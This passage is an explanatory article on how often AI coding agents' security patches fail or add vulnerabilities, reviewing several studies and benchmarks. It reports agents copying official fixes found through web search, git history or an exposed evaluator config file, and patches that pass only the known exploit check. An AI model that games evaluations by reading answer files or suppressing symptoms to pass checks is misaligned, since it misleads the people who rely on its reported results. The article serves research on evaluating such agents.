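Ordinary antivirus tests tend to miss these flaws because they check whether malware disappears, and in an Aikido attack it does, along with something else. A tester can plant an EICAR file from an ordinary account, redirect its folder while the clean-up is pending, and check that a marker file in a protected folder survives. The test should cover restarts, restored files and cloud files as well as immediate deletion. Even without the redirection, a test with a cloud-tagged file might have exposed half of RedSun, because the detected file would have come back. In 2022, more than three years before RedSun, SafeBreach urged all vendors to test for this type of flaw.

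The EICAR test string can't reliably show whether an antivirus product is vulnerable to planted signatures, because products recognise it only when it makes up a whole file. A database that survives with the string in one of its fields may still be vulnerable. A vendor can instead add a different harmless signature to a test version of its product, then enter that signature through sign-up forms, comments and log messages on a copy of a customer's system. The product fails the test if it removes a file that also holds other people's data.

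Administrators can also investigate EICAR alerts connected with unknown programs, as Huntress advises, because RedSun triggers such an alert as part of its normal operation. The alert is easy to dismiss because the EICAR file is harmless, but if nobody in the organisation was running a test, someone else may have planted the file to start a clean-up.

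## How often AI-written security patches add new vulnerabilities

The hot patch and the antivirus products followed rules that their developers had written in advance. A coding agent built on a language model writes a new patch for each flaw, so each patch can contain its own mistake. The research lab of 1Password, a password manager company, asked two leading models to repair serious vulnerabilities. Its paper *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that about a quarter of the patches fixed the flaw cleanly. About one in 22 added a new vulnerability, but patches much more often failed by leaving the original flaw open.

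### Six flaws and 6,480 patches

1Password calls its test FLAWED, short for "Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects". The researchers chose six flaws disclosed so recently that the models had probably not seen the fixes in training.

| Software | What it does | What the flaw allows |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel ("Copy Fail") | Runs the operating system | A local user gains full control |
| Apache ActiveMQ | Passes messages between programs | An outsider runs code on the server |
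| Google Chrome on macOS | Browses the web | The browser uses memory it has already released |
| Exim | Delivers email | Anyone who can connect runs code on the server |
| Spring AI | Adds AI features to Java programs | An outsider runs code on the server |
| Gemini CLI | Google's coding agent for the command line | An attacker runs code on the machine |

A complete fix for each of the six flaws needed changes in several files, functions or code paths. The researchers gave each flaw to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. They wrote nine prompt templates per flaw, some containing wrong information, and ran them in three environments. Each model produced 20 patches per template in each environment, or 540 per flaw, for a total of 6,480 across both models. The researchers removed 400 attempts in which the model seemed to have looked for the official fix and analysed the other 6,080.

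They had expected the models to produce a clean fix more than 67% of the time. The actual figure was 26.0%.

| Outcome | Share of patches | Out of 1,000 patches |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw fixed, nothing else changed | 26.0% | 260 |
| Flaw fixed, but other behaviour changed | 20.1% | 201 |
| Flaw not fixed | 49.3% | 493 |
| Flaw fixed, new vulnerability added | 2.3% | 23 |
| Flaw not fixed, new vulnerability added | 2.2% | 22 |

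1Password's article combines the last three outcomes into one figure, 53.9%. The breakdown comes from two accounts of the full paper, Underhill's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* (2026) and flyingpenguin's hostile blog post *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*.

Suppose a company merges 1,000 such patches without review and closes each ticket at the same time. About 484 of the patches fix the flaw, and the other 515 or so leave it open. About 45 of the 1,000 add a new vulnerability, and roughly half of those also fix the old flaw, so they would pass a test for it. For every patch that adds a vulnerability, about 11 leave the company wrongly believing that a flaw is fixed. Many of the patches that left the flaw open did block the attack in the prompt, but the researchers counted a flaw as fixed only if no known route to it remained.

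Some of the 201 patches that changed other behaviour are harmful. Some rejected valid input along with malicious input, and some subtly altered how the program read expressions. Others replaced an allowlist, which names everything the program accepts, with a denylist, which names only what it refuses. 1Password counts this as a change in behaviour, but it also weakens the defence, because a denylist lets through any attack it doesn't list.

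1Password deliberately chose six hard cases, so these rates don't predict results for ordinary bugs. The share of clean fixes also varied considerably between the six. In CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken*, Tim Jarrett, vice president of product at the security company Veracode, says automation can easily patch some flaws, such as SQL injection. He says cross-site scripting, where an attacker plants code in a web page that other visitors open, is harder to patch because attackers can often exploit the same flaw in several ways. An agent would probably do much better on the online shop's search box than on the Linux kernel.

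### Fixes that depend on the attack staying the same

Underhill reports that 37.5% of the patches in the top two rows of the table, or about 173 of 461, were fragile, meaning they blocked the way to the dangerous code but left the code itself in place.

In the Spring AI flaw, for example, a user's text could reach an evaluator, a component that executes short expressions, and this one was powerful enough to run an attacker's commands. Both models often responded by escaping certain characters in the user's text so that the evaluator would treat them as ordinary text. That stopped the proof of concept, the sample attack in the prompt, but left the evaluator as powerful as before. An attacker who found an input without those characters, or another route to the evaluator, might still be able to run commands. A robust fix replaces the evaluator with a restricted one that cannot run commands,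 whatever text reaches it.

A fragile fix can be useful for a few days, as a firewall rule can, but it is a poor reason to close a ticket. It is safe only if the developer thought of every dangerous input and nobody later adds a new route to the evaluator.

According to 1Password's page for its research lab, 17% of all patches were robust fixes. This fits the other figures if "robust" means clean and not fragile. Underhill quotes Keith Hoodlet, who headed the lab, as saying that 17% of the *clean* fixes were robust. That can't be right, because about 216 of the 260 clean fixes would then be fragile, more than the 173 fragile fixes in both groups combined.

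### Wrong guidance is worse than none

Developers who ask an agent to fix a flaw often suggest a cause or a fix. 1Password varied this guidance and found a large effect, but the published success rates with correct guidance look contradictory. 1Password's article gives 31%, while Underhill gives 65.0%.

The two figures almost certainly measure different things. The 31% covers only clean fixes, while Underhill's "fix-success rate" seems to include every patch that closed the flaw, even if it changed other behaviour. His rates are 65.0% with correct guidance, 50.4% with none and 15.2% with wrong guidance. If these rates counted only clean fixes, at least 69% of the patches would have to come from prompts with wrong guidance for the overall average to be as low as 26.0%, and the 65.0% would still contradict 1Password's 31%.

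1Password's article also says that success "fell to just 15%" with wrong guidance. That appears to be the same 15.2%. If so, the article compares clean fixes under correct guidance with all fixes under wrong guidance, and the share of clean fixes under wrong guidance is lower than 15%.

By Underhill's figures, correct guidance raises the success rate by about 15 percentage points and wrong guidance lowers it by about 35. A developer's guidance therefore has to be right about 71% of the time to help on balance. An experienced maintainer may well be right that often about familiar code, but a scanner's automatic diagnosis or a guess copied from a bug report may not be. Underhill reports the researchers' advice that developers leave out guidance they are unsure of.

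The models often followed wrong guidance even when it contradicted the results of running the program, a step meant to catch bad diagnoses. Detailed prompts helped more, raising the success rate from 51.8% to 76.3%, but did little to reduce the number of new vulnerabilities.

### Errors in the grading

According to flyingpenguin, the two models graded the patches, including their own, and their grades matched the researchers' review only 65.9% of the time. With that much disagreement, small differences between the outcome rates mean little. The drop from 65.0% to 15.2% is probably too large for grading errors to explain.

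The graders compared each patch with the maintainers' official fix. For Copy Fail, that fix contained an off-by-one error, a miscount by one that may make a program read or write just past the end of its data. The kernel's maintainers corrected the error in their next change, but the graders' reference included only the faulty version. Of 783 patches for Copy Fail, 248 contained the same error, and the graders caught it in 24. Counting the other 224 would raise the overall share of patches that added a vulnerability from 4.5% to as much as 8%.

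Similarly, in the Chrome results, about 40% of the patches that took the right general approach moved the flaw into a callback, a function the program runs later, instead of removing it. The graders accepted many of these as clean fixes.

flyingpenguin accuses 1Password of disinformation because it led with figures that its own paper showed to be wrong. However, the paper disclosed both errors, and 1Password released all 6,480 patches, so anyone can grade them again. Both errors also made the models look better than they were, so correcting them would strengthen the main finding.

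Graders can also be too strict. *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (giovannigatti, 2026), a separate test of five models, found that five of its security tests rejected valid fixes that differed from the expected one. Correcting those tests raised each model's success rate by 3 to 7 percentage points.

flyingpenguin's more serious objection is that 1Password did not ask human developers to fix the same six flaws. The kernel's maintainers got Copy Fail slightly wrong on their first attempt, so a human rate might not have been close to 100% either. The figures for human fixes given earlier mostly come from ordinary bugs and are no substitute.

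### Anthropic's response and the October revision

When 1Password asked the companies whose models it had tested to comment, Anthropic replied that models now write patches faster than anyone can verify them. It recommended checking patches by running them instead of reading them, and keeping human experts as the final reviewers for now.

In 1Password's study, each patch attempt, including automated validation, cost an average of $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Claude Opus 4.8. At the overall success rate, a clean fix costs roughly $8 to $11 in model fees. That is very cheap, but each clean fix comes with about three patches that are not clean, and an engineer has to identify the clean one. 1Password did not measure the cost of that work.

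Others criticised the test conditions. The researchers had used default settings, limited the cost of each attempt and sometimes supplied wrong information, because real developers do the same. 1Password now acknowledges feedback that these constraints may have limited the agents' performance. A team that pays for longer runs and better tests might get better results. 1Password says the effect of stronger verification would be useful to study next.

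It added this acknowledgement when it revised the article in October 2026, keeping the main figures but changing the emphasis. In August, the lab's page headed the study "AI-generated vulnerability patches still require expert human review". Hoodlet's summary at the time, quoted by IT Brief UK, was that models produce defective fixes 53.9% of the time "when complex patches are required". The October title is about the quality of the information given to the models, and the article says early on that the 26% is an average over prompts of mixed accuracy. A note at the end says Hoodlet was an author of the August paper but not of the October updates.

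The revised wording is fairer because the 26.0% average depends partly on how many prompts with wrong guidance the researchers chose to include. Even so, the 31% with correct guidance was less than half of what the researchers had expected.

### New scanner findings after a rewrite

Many remediation agents never see a flaw like Copy Fail. They work through lists of scanner alerts, and Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, tested something closer to that job. He took 26 short programming tasks from LLMSecEval, a set of prompts designed to test whether models write secure code. The tasks covered nine common weaknesses, including SQL injection and hard-coded passwords. Four Claude models then went through the same steps:

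1. The model writes a Python program for the task.
2. CodeQL and Bandit, two static analysis tools, scan the program, and the same model separately reviews it for vulnerabilities.
3. The system adds background to the model's review, such as known attack techniques and advice on secure Python.
4. The model rewrites the program.
5. CodeQL and Bandit scan the new version.

Surikov ran this process in two forms. In the first, the model was given only the review and the background to rewrite the program. In the second, it was also given the scanners' findings. He repeated each form ten times with each model, for a total of 2,080 rewrites.

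| Rewrites with a new type of finding | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model did not see the scanner results | 18.5% | 18.5% | 20.4% | 21.5% |
| Model saw the scanner results | 18.1% | 15.0% | 21.9% | 17.7% |

Between 15% and 22% of the rewrites introduced at least one type of finding that the first scan had not reported. The average number of findings per program still fell, by 42% in the first form and 57% in the second.

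Opus 4.8 wrote the cleanest first drafts, but its rewrites improved them less than average. In the first form, they reduced the findings by only 9%, and about a third of the remaining findings were new. A rewrite of fairly clean code has less to repair but just as many chances to introduce a flaw. An agent that rewrites code on weak suspicion could therefore make good code slightly worse.

An attacker may be unable to exploit the pattern that a scanner reports. Surikov also did not test whether the rewritten programs still worked, so a rewrite that deleted the database query would have counted as a success.

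### Ordinary bug fixes, compared with developers' own

Coding agents also add vulnerabilities while fixing bugs unrelated to security. *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee, 2025) compares patches written by models and by developers for the same issues. It uses more than 20,000 real GitHub issues from SWE-bench, a collection of bug reports and feature requests with the developers' own solutions.

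The researchers tested two standalone models, Meta's Llama 3.3 and OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 nano, and four agent frameworks, which are programs that let a model explore and edit a whole project. They used three static analysis tools to look for vulnerabilities that a patch had added. They kept a case only if at least two tools flagged the same file, and then checked it by hand.

| Source of patches | Issues attempted | Confirmed new vulnerabilities | Issues affected |
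|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 21,294 | 135 | 131 |
| Developers | 21,294 | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 | 2,294 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 2,294 | 3 | 3 |
| Developers | 2,294 | 2 | 2 |
| OpenHands | 2,294 | 44 | 11 |
| SWE-agent | 2,294 | 4 | 4 |
| AutoCodeRover | 2,294 | 3 | 3 |
| HoneyComb | 2,294 | 2 | 2 |

Llama 3.3 added about 11 times as many confirmed vulnerabilities as the developers did. On the smaller test set, GPT-5.4 nano added three and the developers two, which is too close to show a difference.

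In some patches the researchers inspected, Llama replaced a project's safe component with a simpler one. One issue asked for stronger protection of stored passwords. The project already used Argon2, which is deliberately slow so that an attacker who steals the database can't test guesses quickly. Instead of upgrading it, Llama wrote a replacement based on SHA-256, which is much faster, and added a password check that used MD5, which is fast and obsolete. The patch would have passed a functional test because users could still log in.

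OpenHands made a similar mistake in Django, a framework for building websites. Django was producing invalid database queries in one situation, and its developers fixed this by removing a sorting instruction before building the query. OpenHands instead bypassed Django's query builder and wrote the query by hand, inserting column names directly into the text. That created a possible SQL injection, the same kind of flaw as in the online shop.

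OpenHands had by far the most vulnerabilities of any framework, but 35 of its 44 came from three issues. Its patch for one of those issues was more than 500,000 lines long. Across all the systems, patches with vulnerabilities tended to change more files than average. Sajadi and colleagues suggest testing whether limiting patch size would help, but they caution that larger or more heavily modified files also have more chances to produce warnings from several tools.

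The ratio of 11 depends heavily on the filtering. The tools initially raised 1,440 alerts for Llama's patches and 1,398 for the developers', and the gap appeared only after the researchers removed alerts raised by a single tool. They later checked 60 of the discarded alerts and found six real weaknesses, four of them in developers' patches. The true counts are therefore probably higher than 135 for Llama and 12 for the developers, but nobody knows by how much.

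### Why the rates differ so widely

| | 1Password | Surikov | Sajadi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Repair six hard vulnerabilities | Rewrite short programs that the model has just written | Resolve ordinary bug reports and feature requests |
| What counts as a new flaw | A vulnerability, in the judgement of the two models | A new type of finding from either of two scanners | Agreement between two tools, confirmed by hand |
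| Rate | 4.5% of patches | 15–22% of rewrites | 0.6% of issues, for Llama 3.3 |

Much of the difference between these rates comes from how the researchers counted, so the rates don't show that rewriting a short program is more dangerous than patching the Linux kernel. Sajadi and colleagues confirmed 135 of the 1,440 alerts on Llama's patches, or about 9%. If the same share of Surikov's rewrites with new findings were confirmed, his rate would fall from 15–22% to about 2%. The real share could be quite different, since he chose tasks that invite security mistakes.

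The tasks differ as well. An ordinary bug report may involve code that no attacker can reach, while every patch in 1Password's test changed code that attackers could already exploit. 1Password's figures are therefore the most relevant for a team that wants an agent to repair serious vulnerabilities, while Surikov's are more relevant to an agent that clears scanner alerts.

### Newer models

In August, CyberScoop pointed out that 1Password had not tested Anthropic's Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, newer models that their makers promote as much stronger at security work. These studies give mixed results on whether newer models introduce fewer problems. On the same 2,294 issues, GPT-5.4 nano added a third as many vulnerabilities as the older Llama 3.3, although the numbers are small. In Surikov's test, Sonnet 5 introduced new findings more often than Sonnet 4.6 in both forms of the process.

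CyberScoop reports that about 56% of newly written code passed Veracode's security checks on average, and that newer models such as GPT-5.5 came close to 70%. GPT-5.5 is also one of the two models that did poorly on 1Password's six flaws, so writing a secure program from scratch is evidently easier than finding every route to a flaw in a large program that somebody else wrote.

### Trying an agent on flaws already fixed

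A team can test an agent on its own code instead of relying on these averages. 1Password suggests running its published tools on vulnerabilities the team has already fixed. The team restores the code from before the fix, gives the agent the original ticket, and compares the agent's patch with the known fix and the expected behaviour. About twenty attempts at each flaw would show how much the results vary, and a few tickets with a wrong diagnosis would show how easily the agent is misled.

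The team should compare each patch with the final version of its own fix, including any later corrections, because the Copy Fail graders made mistakes by using the first version. An engineer should grade at least a sample by hand, since a model's grades may agree with a person's only two-thirds of the time. To keep the agent from finding the answer, the team also has to remove the later history from the copy of the code and block access to the public repository. In 1Password's test, the models seem to have looked for the official fix in about 6% of attempts.

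## Patches that stop the known attack and leave the flaw

About half of the patches in 1Password's test left the flaw open. Many of these still blocked the attack described in the prompt, so a team that reran only that attack would have accepted them. The automated test that decides whether a patch counts as correct is called an oracle, and the choice of oracle can change an agent's score by 30 percentage points or more. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) measured this effect by checking every patch against four oracles.

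### What the four oracles check

The researchers collected 112 old security-relevant bugs (25 in C or C++, 62 in Go and 25 in Rust) from 84 open-source projects. For each bug, they gave an agent a description and the project's code from before the official fix, then put the agent's patch through four checks.

| Oracle | What the evaluator runs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Build | The compiler | Is the patched code still a valid program? |
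| Proof of concept (PoC) | The input known to trigger the flaw, ten times | Does that input still crash the program? |
| Regression tests | The tests the project already had | Do the functions those tests cover still work? |
| Developer's tests | The tests the maintainers added with their own fix | Does the program behave as the maintainers intended on inputs close to the bug? |

The evaluator runs the PoC ten times because some flaws, such as race conditions, cause a crash only occasionally.

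A patch can pass the first three checks without repairing anything. If an agent deletes the vulnerable feature, the program may still compile, the PoC no longer crashes it, and the old tests pass as long as none of them uses the feature. The developers' tests are harder to pass this way because the maintainers wrote them for that bug, often to confirm that the patch fixes the cause and keeps the feature working. The researchers kept a bug only if the maintainers' own patch passed all four checks.

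### Two patches for PHP's range() function

PHP's range() function lists the values between two endpoints. For example, range(1, 4) gives 1, 2, 3 and 4, and range('a', 'd') gives the letters a to d. The endpoints can also be a mix of numbers and text. In range(9.9, '0'), PHP should convert the text '0' to a number and count down from 9.9.

The function has to decide whether to treat its endpoints as text or numbers. PHP gives each type of value an internal code number. The vulnerable version added the two endpoints' codes and assumed that both were text if the sum was at least twice the code for text. This is like checking that two people are both at least 18 by checking that their ages add up to at least 36, a test that a 30-year-old and a six-year-old would pass. Some mixed pairs passed in the same way, and PHP crashed when it tried to read a non-text value as text.

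Le and colleagues compare two patches. The maintainers' patch replaces the sum with a direct check for mixed endpoints, so PHP converts the text and returns a list of numbers. The other patch leaves the faulty sum in place and adds a check just before PHP reads the text, which raises an error if either endpoint is not text.

| Check | Maintainers' patch | Defensive patch |
|---|---|---|
| The PoC no longer crashes PHP | Pass | Pass |
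| PHP's existing tests | Pass | Pass |
| range(9.9, '0') returns the correct list | Pass | Fail, with an error |

According to the paper, the call that crashed PHP was range(9.9, []), where the second endpoint is an empty list, but the title of the PHP bug report it cites gives range(9.9, '0'). If the title is right, the defensive patch only replaces a crash on a valid call with an error, and the PoC check accepts the patch because it tests only for the crash.

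The defensive patch breaks programs that rely on mixed endpoints and fails the developer's test, but it seems to prevent the unsafe read and leaves no obvious way to attack PHP.

### Results for three generations of Claude

Le and colleagues ran all 112 bugs with three Claude models in the same open-source coding agent.

| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed existing tests | Passed developer's tests | Stopped the crash but failed developer's tests |
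|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 38 bugs |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 41 bugs |
| Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 33 bugs |

Opus 4.7 wrote patches that stopped the crash for 101 bugs, but about a third of those patches failed the developer's tests. Nearly every patch passed the existing tests, so those tests were little help in finding the ones that failed.

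In the paper's figures, the share of developers' tests passed rose by 16.9 percentage points over the full period, and the share of crashes stopped rose by 12.5. The gap between the two is still large, but it has narrowed a little. This contradicts the paper's argument that newer models improve faster at stopping crashes than at satisfying maintainers.

Extra information helped the agent stop crashes more than it helped it pass the developer's tests. In the Go projects, Sonnet 4.0 stopped 16 more crashes when it could read the PoC as source code, but it passed the developer's tests for only four more bugs. Instructions for building and testing the C and C++ projects raised the share of crashes stopped from 72% to 92%, and the share of developer's tests passed from 28% to 36%. An agent that can rerun the PoC or the build seems to use that ability mainly to pass the check it can rerun.

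These percentages come from single runs on fairly well-maintained projects, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. Developers' tests can also reject a valid fix that differs from the official one. *PatchEval-Verified*, a set of 230 repair tasks, includes revised tests intended to reduce this problem.

### Agents that found the official fix

A high score can also come from copying. Le and colleagues describe three cases in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found the answer because the test set-up left it within reach:

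- Web search. While repairing a Go compression library, the agent spent its first four actions fetching web pages, and the fourth page was the official fix. It cited that page in its final message.
- Git history. The report on an HTML-cleaning library mentioned an earlier bug. The agent searched the project's version history for it, found a change that made the same edit as the official fix, and followed it almost line by line.
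- A configuration file. In an early version of the set-up, the agent could open the evaluator's folder. A file there gave the location of the official patch, and the agent's edits matched that patch exactly.

The first two patches passed the developer's tests, so even the strictest of the four oracles cannot distinguish a copied fix from one the agent worked out. Searching the history is reasonable, and a human developer would probably do the same, but the resulting score is weak evidence of how well the agent would fix new flaws, for which nobody has published a fix. The main experiments blocked all three routes, but a vendor's tests may not. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* advises buyers to ask whether the agent had internet access or the project's history.

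Errors in the test setup can also lower a score. In one case, the agent wrote a correct fix but added its own test to a file that the maintainers had also changed. The evaluator could not insert the maintainers' test into the altered file, so it recorded a failure. These conflicts affected as many as 32% of the bugs in one full run. The researchers now restore the affected test files before applying the maintainers' tests.

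### From 97% on SEC-bench to 59% on PatchBench

SEC-bench is a widely used set of 300 flaws in C and C++ programs. In its patching task, the agent receives the code, a vulnerability report and a proof of concept (PoC) that triggers the flaw, and returns a patch (Lee, 2025, *SEC-bench*). The benchmark tests only whether the PoC still triggers the flaw. In tests by Shen, Li and colleagues (2026, *PATCHBENCH*), OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of these patching tasks.

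The researchers suspected that the agents were partly remembering old fixes. About 25% of the patches from three agents closely resembled the official ones, compared with 11% when the same models saw only the vulnerable code. This is weak evidence of memorisation, because a missing length check may have only one natural repair, and an agent that can see the whole project is more likely to find it.

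Shallow fixes were a bigger problem. Shen and colleagues describe one in mruby, a compact version of the Ruby language. Its compiler should pack the arguments of a function call into an array when there are 15 or more, but a wrong number in the code meant that it sometimes left 15 arguments unpacked. The part of mruby that runs the program still treated them as an array, and read memory it should not have. The maintainers corrected the number. The agent instead added a check where the program had crashed. This stopped the reported crash, which involved a text operation, but a similar operation on arrays still caused the same bad read.

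A crash report lists the functions that were running when the program failed, and agents tend to look for the fix there. In 92 SEC-bench tasks, the maintainers had fixed the flaw outside those functions. In those tasks, 64% of Codex's patches changed a listed function and still stopped the proof-of-concept attack.

PatchBench makes both shortcuts harder. Shen and colleagues built its 213 tasks from flaws in 32 projects:

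1. They chose flaws whose official fix lay outside the functions in the crash report.
2. They reversed each official fix and applied the result to the newest version of the project that would accept it, which transplanted the old flaw into newer code.
3. They renamed variables, rewrote loops and rearranged the surrounding code so that the old fix no longer applied.
4. They prepared a reference patch by hand that repaired the cause and changed nothing else.
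5. They generated extra inputs by fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of slightly altered inputs. Some of these crashed the vulnerable program but not the repaired one, and others were harmless to both.

The agent gets the code, the crash report and the original PoC, but not the extra inputs. The task counts as solved only if the agent's patch passes a security check and a behaviour check. The patch passes the security check if none of the crashing inputs still triggers an error. It passes the behaviour check if it produces the same output as the reference patch on the harmless inputs, without new memory errors, and passes the project's own tests.

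| Agent and model | Passed the PoC | Passed the security check | Passed the behaviour check | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
| Average of all 11 agents tested | 83.1% | 65.9% | 63.4% | 45.3% |

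Codex's patches passed the proof-of-concept exploit test about as often as they had on SEC-bench, even though close copies of official patches had almost disappeared. Passing that test evidently did not depend on memorized fixes. The drop to 59.2% comes from the stricter grading.

PoC scores also rank the agents incorrectly. A team that relied on them would choose OpenHands with GPT-5 over OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash, although the Gemini version solved slightly more tasks. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task improved Codex only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

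PatchBench selects flaws that are hard to locate from the crash report, so on a typical backlog agents would probably do better and the gap between the PoC score and the final score would probably be smaller.

### Whether such a patch is worse than no fix

Le and colleagues argue that a patch that blocks the proof-of-concept exploit but breaks part of a feature is "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance and hides the underlying vulnerability.

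*VulnRepairEval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an incomplete fix in PyYAML, a Python library for reading configuration files. The fix for CVE-2020-1747 still left a way for attackers to run their own code, and this remaining flaw was later listed as CVE-2020-14343. Anyone who installed the first fix and assumed the problem was solved was still exposed.

But "strictly worse" is too strong, because a patch that blocks a published exploit still stops attackers who can only copy it. The false assurance also does little harm if the team leaves the ticket open.

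The claim also assumes that the vulnerability is still there, but a patch can fail the developer's tests for other reasons. The defensive PHP patch, for example, fails because it rejects valid input. Le and colleagues did not try to attack the 33 patches by Opus 4.7 that stopped the crash but failed the developer's tests, so nobody knows how many of them an attacker could exploit.

PatchBench gives a better idea of the proportion because it tests security and behaviour separately. Codex produced 81 patches that passed the PoC but failed the full grading. The published rates imply that 33 of these still crashed on a variant of the attack, so at least two in five left a flaw that testers could trigger. A crash in a test does not prove that an attacker could take control of the program, however. The other 48 failed only on behaviour, but some of them were also bad repairs. The researchers examined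 18 Codex patches that failed only the output comparison and concluded that none had fixed the vulnerability.

### Replaying variants of the attack

The easiest way to improve on a single PoC is to test the patch with several. A tester fuzzes the vulnerable program, starting from the original PoC, and keeps every altered input that still crashes it. The patch passes only if the patched program crashes on none of them. In PatchBench, 20 minutes of fuzzing per task was enough to reject 33 of the 207 Codex patches that had passed the original PoC.

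In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) used an easier set of 178 C and C++ flaws and fuzzed for 12 hours per bug. Codex, this time with the older GPT-5.2, produced 174 patches that passed the PoC and the project's tests. The variants exposed 21 of them, or 12%. They also exposed 23 of 175 patches from the researchers' own agent, Kumushi.

Variant inputs are good at exposing a check that an agent has placed at the crash site, because they often reach the same flaw by another path. In one PatchBench task, Codex's patch enlarged a list just before the program would have written past the list's end. Other inputs carried the same bad value into different lists, which still overflowed.

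The method has two main limitations. It recognises only failures that the test tools can detect automatically, usually memory errors, so it would miss a login page that lets in the wrong user. And because the inputs come from the vulnerable program, they may never reach code that the patch added. The method mostly requires computer time if the project already has a program for feeding it test inputs. At 12 hours per bug, the 178 flaws needed more than 2,000 hours of fuzzing.

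### Attacking the patched program

Testers can address the second blind spot by fuzzing the patched program itself, which exercises both the old and new code. A fuzzer can only detect flaws that cause a visible failure, such as a crash. A second agent can look for other kinds of flaw by playing the attacker.

In *P2PATCH*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one agent writes an exploit and another writes a patch. The first agent then looks for a different exploit for the same flaw that works against the patched program. The system runs each exploit to confirm that it works, rather than relying on the agents' claims, and the final patch has to block every exploit found. In tests on 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java projects, the attacking agent found another working exploit in 41% of runs after the patch had blocked the first.

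A human-written fix to plexus-utils, a Java library for build tools, stopped the known attack but left a similar one possible. The library unpacks archives into a chosen folder. A malicious archive could contain a file whose name began with "../", which means "one folder up", and so write outside that folder. In 2016 the maintainers added a check that the file's full path started with the path of the chosen folder. But if the chosen folder was /tmp/x/target, a file in /tmp/x/target_EVIL still passed, because its path starts with the same characters. Rerunning the original attack would not have revealed this gap, which the maintainers closed in 2025 by requiring a slash after the folder's name.

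Iranmanesh and colleagues measured the benefit on a separate set of attacks that neither agent saw. A single attempt by Claude Code blocked 78.1% of the attacks that the official fixes block, and the attack-and-repair loop blocked 84.7%. The loop also blocked 62.5% of a second group of attacks that got past the official fixes, compared with 42.1% for the single attempt.

About 15% of the first group still worked after the loop finished. When an attacking agent gives up, there may still be an exploit that it did not find within its budget. The method also needs a copy of the software that runs well enough to attack. A broken test environment can look like a successful defence, so the system records an exploit as "inconclusive" when the build fails or the program times out.

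### Comparing behaviour before and after

Neither method detects a patch that blocks every attack by disabling the feature. In one PatchBench task, an agent stopped an overflow by deleting the code that extracted information about encrypted connections. Comparing the patch with the maintainers' fix would reveal the lost feature, but an agent working on a new flaw has no such fix.

*DeepDiff* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) uses the vulnerable program as the reference instead. It argues that a good patch should change how the program responds to the attack and leave its other behavior unchanged. DeepDiff runs the old and new versions on inputs that did not crash the old one, records the values that the affected function writes, and reports any difference.

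Their main example comes from OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. One function looked up a name and used the result as a position in a table, without checking that the position existed. A faulty patch reversed the test for a successful lookup, so the function rejected every valid name. The attack stopped working, the project compiled and all its tests passed, but the patched version no longer created a file for any ordinary name.

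Sarker and Lahiri tested the method on 251 wrong patches and 134 correct ones. Running the patched program on harmless inputs and watching for crashes caught only 6% of the wrong patches. Comparing behaviour caught 64%, but it also flagged 18% of the correct patches. The comparison caught 10% when the researchers altered the original PoC mechanically instead of asking a language model for inputs that would reach the patched code. They made the wrong patches by introducing small errors into official fixes, so the results may differ for the mistakes that agents make.

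The false alarms often come from deliberate changes, such as when a maintainer who repairs a flaw also decides to reject other doubtful input. Suppose that 20 patches in a batch of 100 are wrong. At the published rates, DeepDiff would flag about 13 of those and about 14 of the 80 good ones, so roughly half of the flagged patches would have a real problem. Each report includes the input that caused the difference, which makes the report quicker to check.

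Some differences remain hard to judge even then. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reviews a similar tool, PatchDiff, that compares agents' patches for ordinary bugs with the developers' own. PatchDiff found suspicious differences in 260 of 877 patches. The tool's researchers checked 77 of these by hand, judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

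Like any before-and-after comparison, DeepDiff also misses an incomplete fix that changes nothing else, so it works best alongside variant attacks.

### Expert review of the root cause

Automated checks can also fail to distinguish between two agents. In the test by Wang and colleagues, 85.4% of Kumushi's patches and 86.0% of Codex's passed the checks using the PoC, the project's tests and the fuzzed variants. The researchers then gave each of these 305 patches to three graduate students with experience in software security, who did not know which agent had written it. The reviewers reproduced the crash, worked out its cause, and decided whether the patch repaired that cause or only suppressed the symptom.

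| | Kumushi | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Patches reviewed | 152 | 153 |
| Repaired the root cause | 129 (84.9%) | 119 (77.8%) |
| Suppressed the symptom | 23 | 34 |
| Also made unrelated changes | 43 | 33 |
| Average model cost per bug | $4.02 | $0.86 |

The reviewers classified 57 of the 305 patches, or 19%, as symptom fixes, even though all of them had passed every automated check. That 19% may include patches that are not exploitable, because a symptom fix only potentially leaves related paths open and the reviewers did not have to demonstrate an attack.

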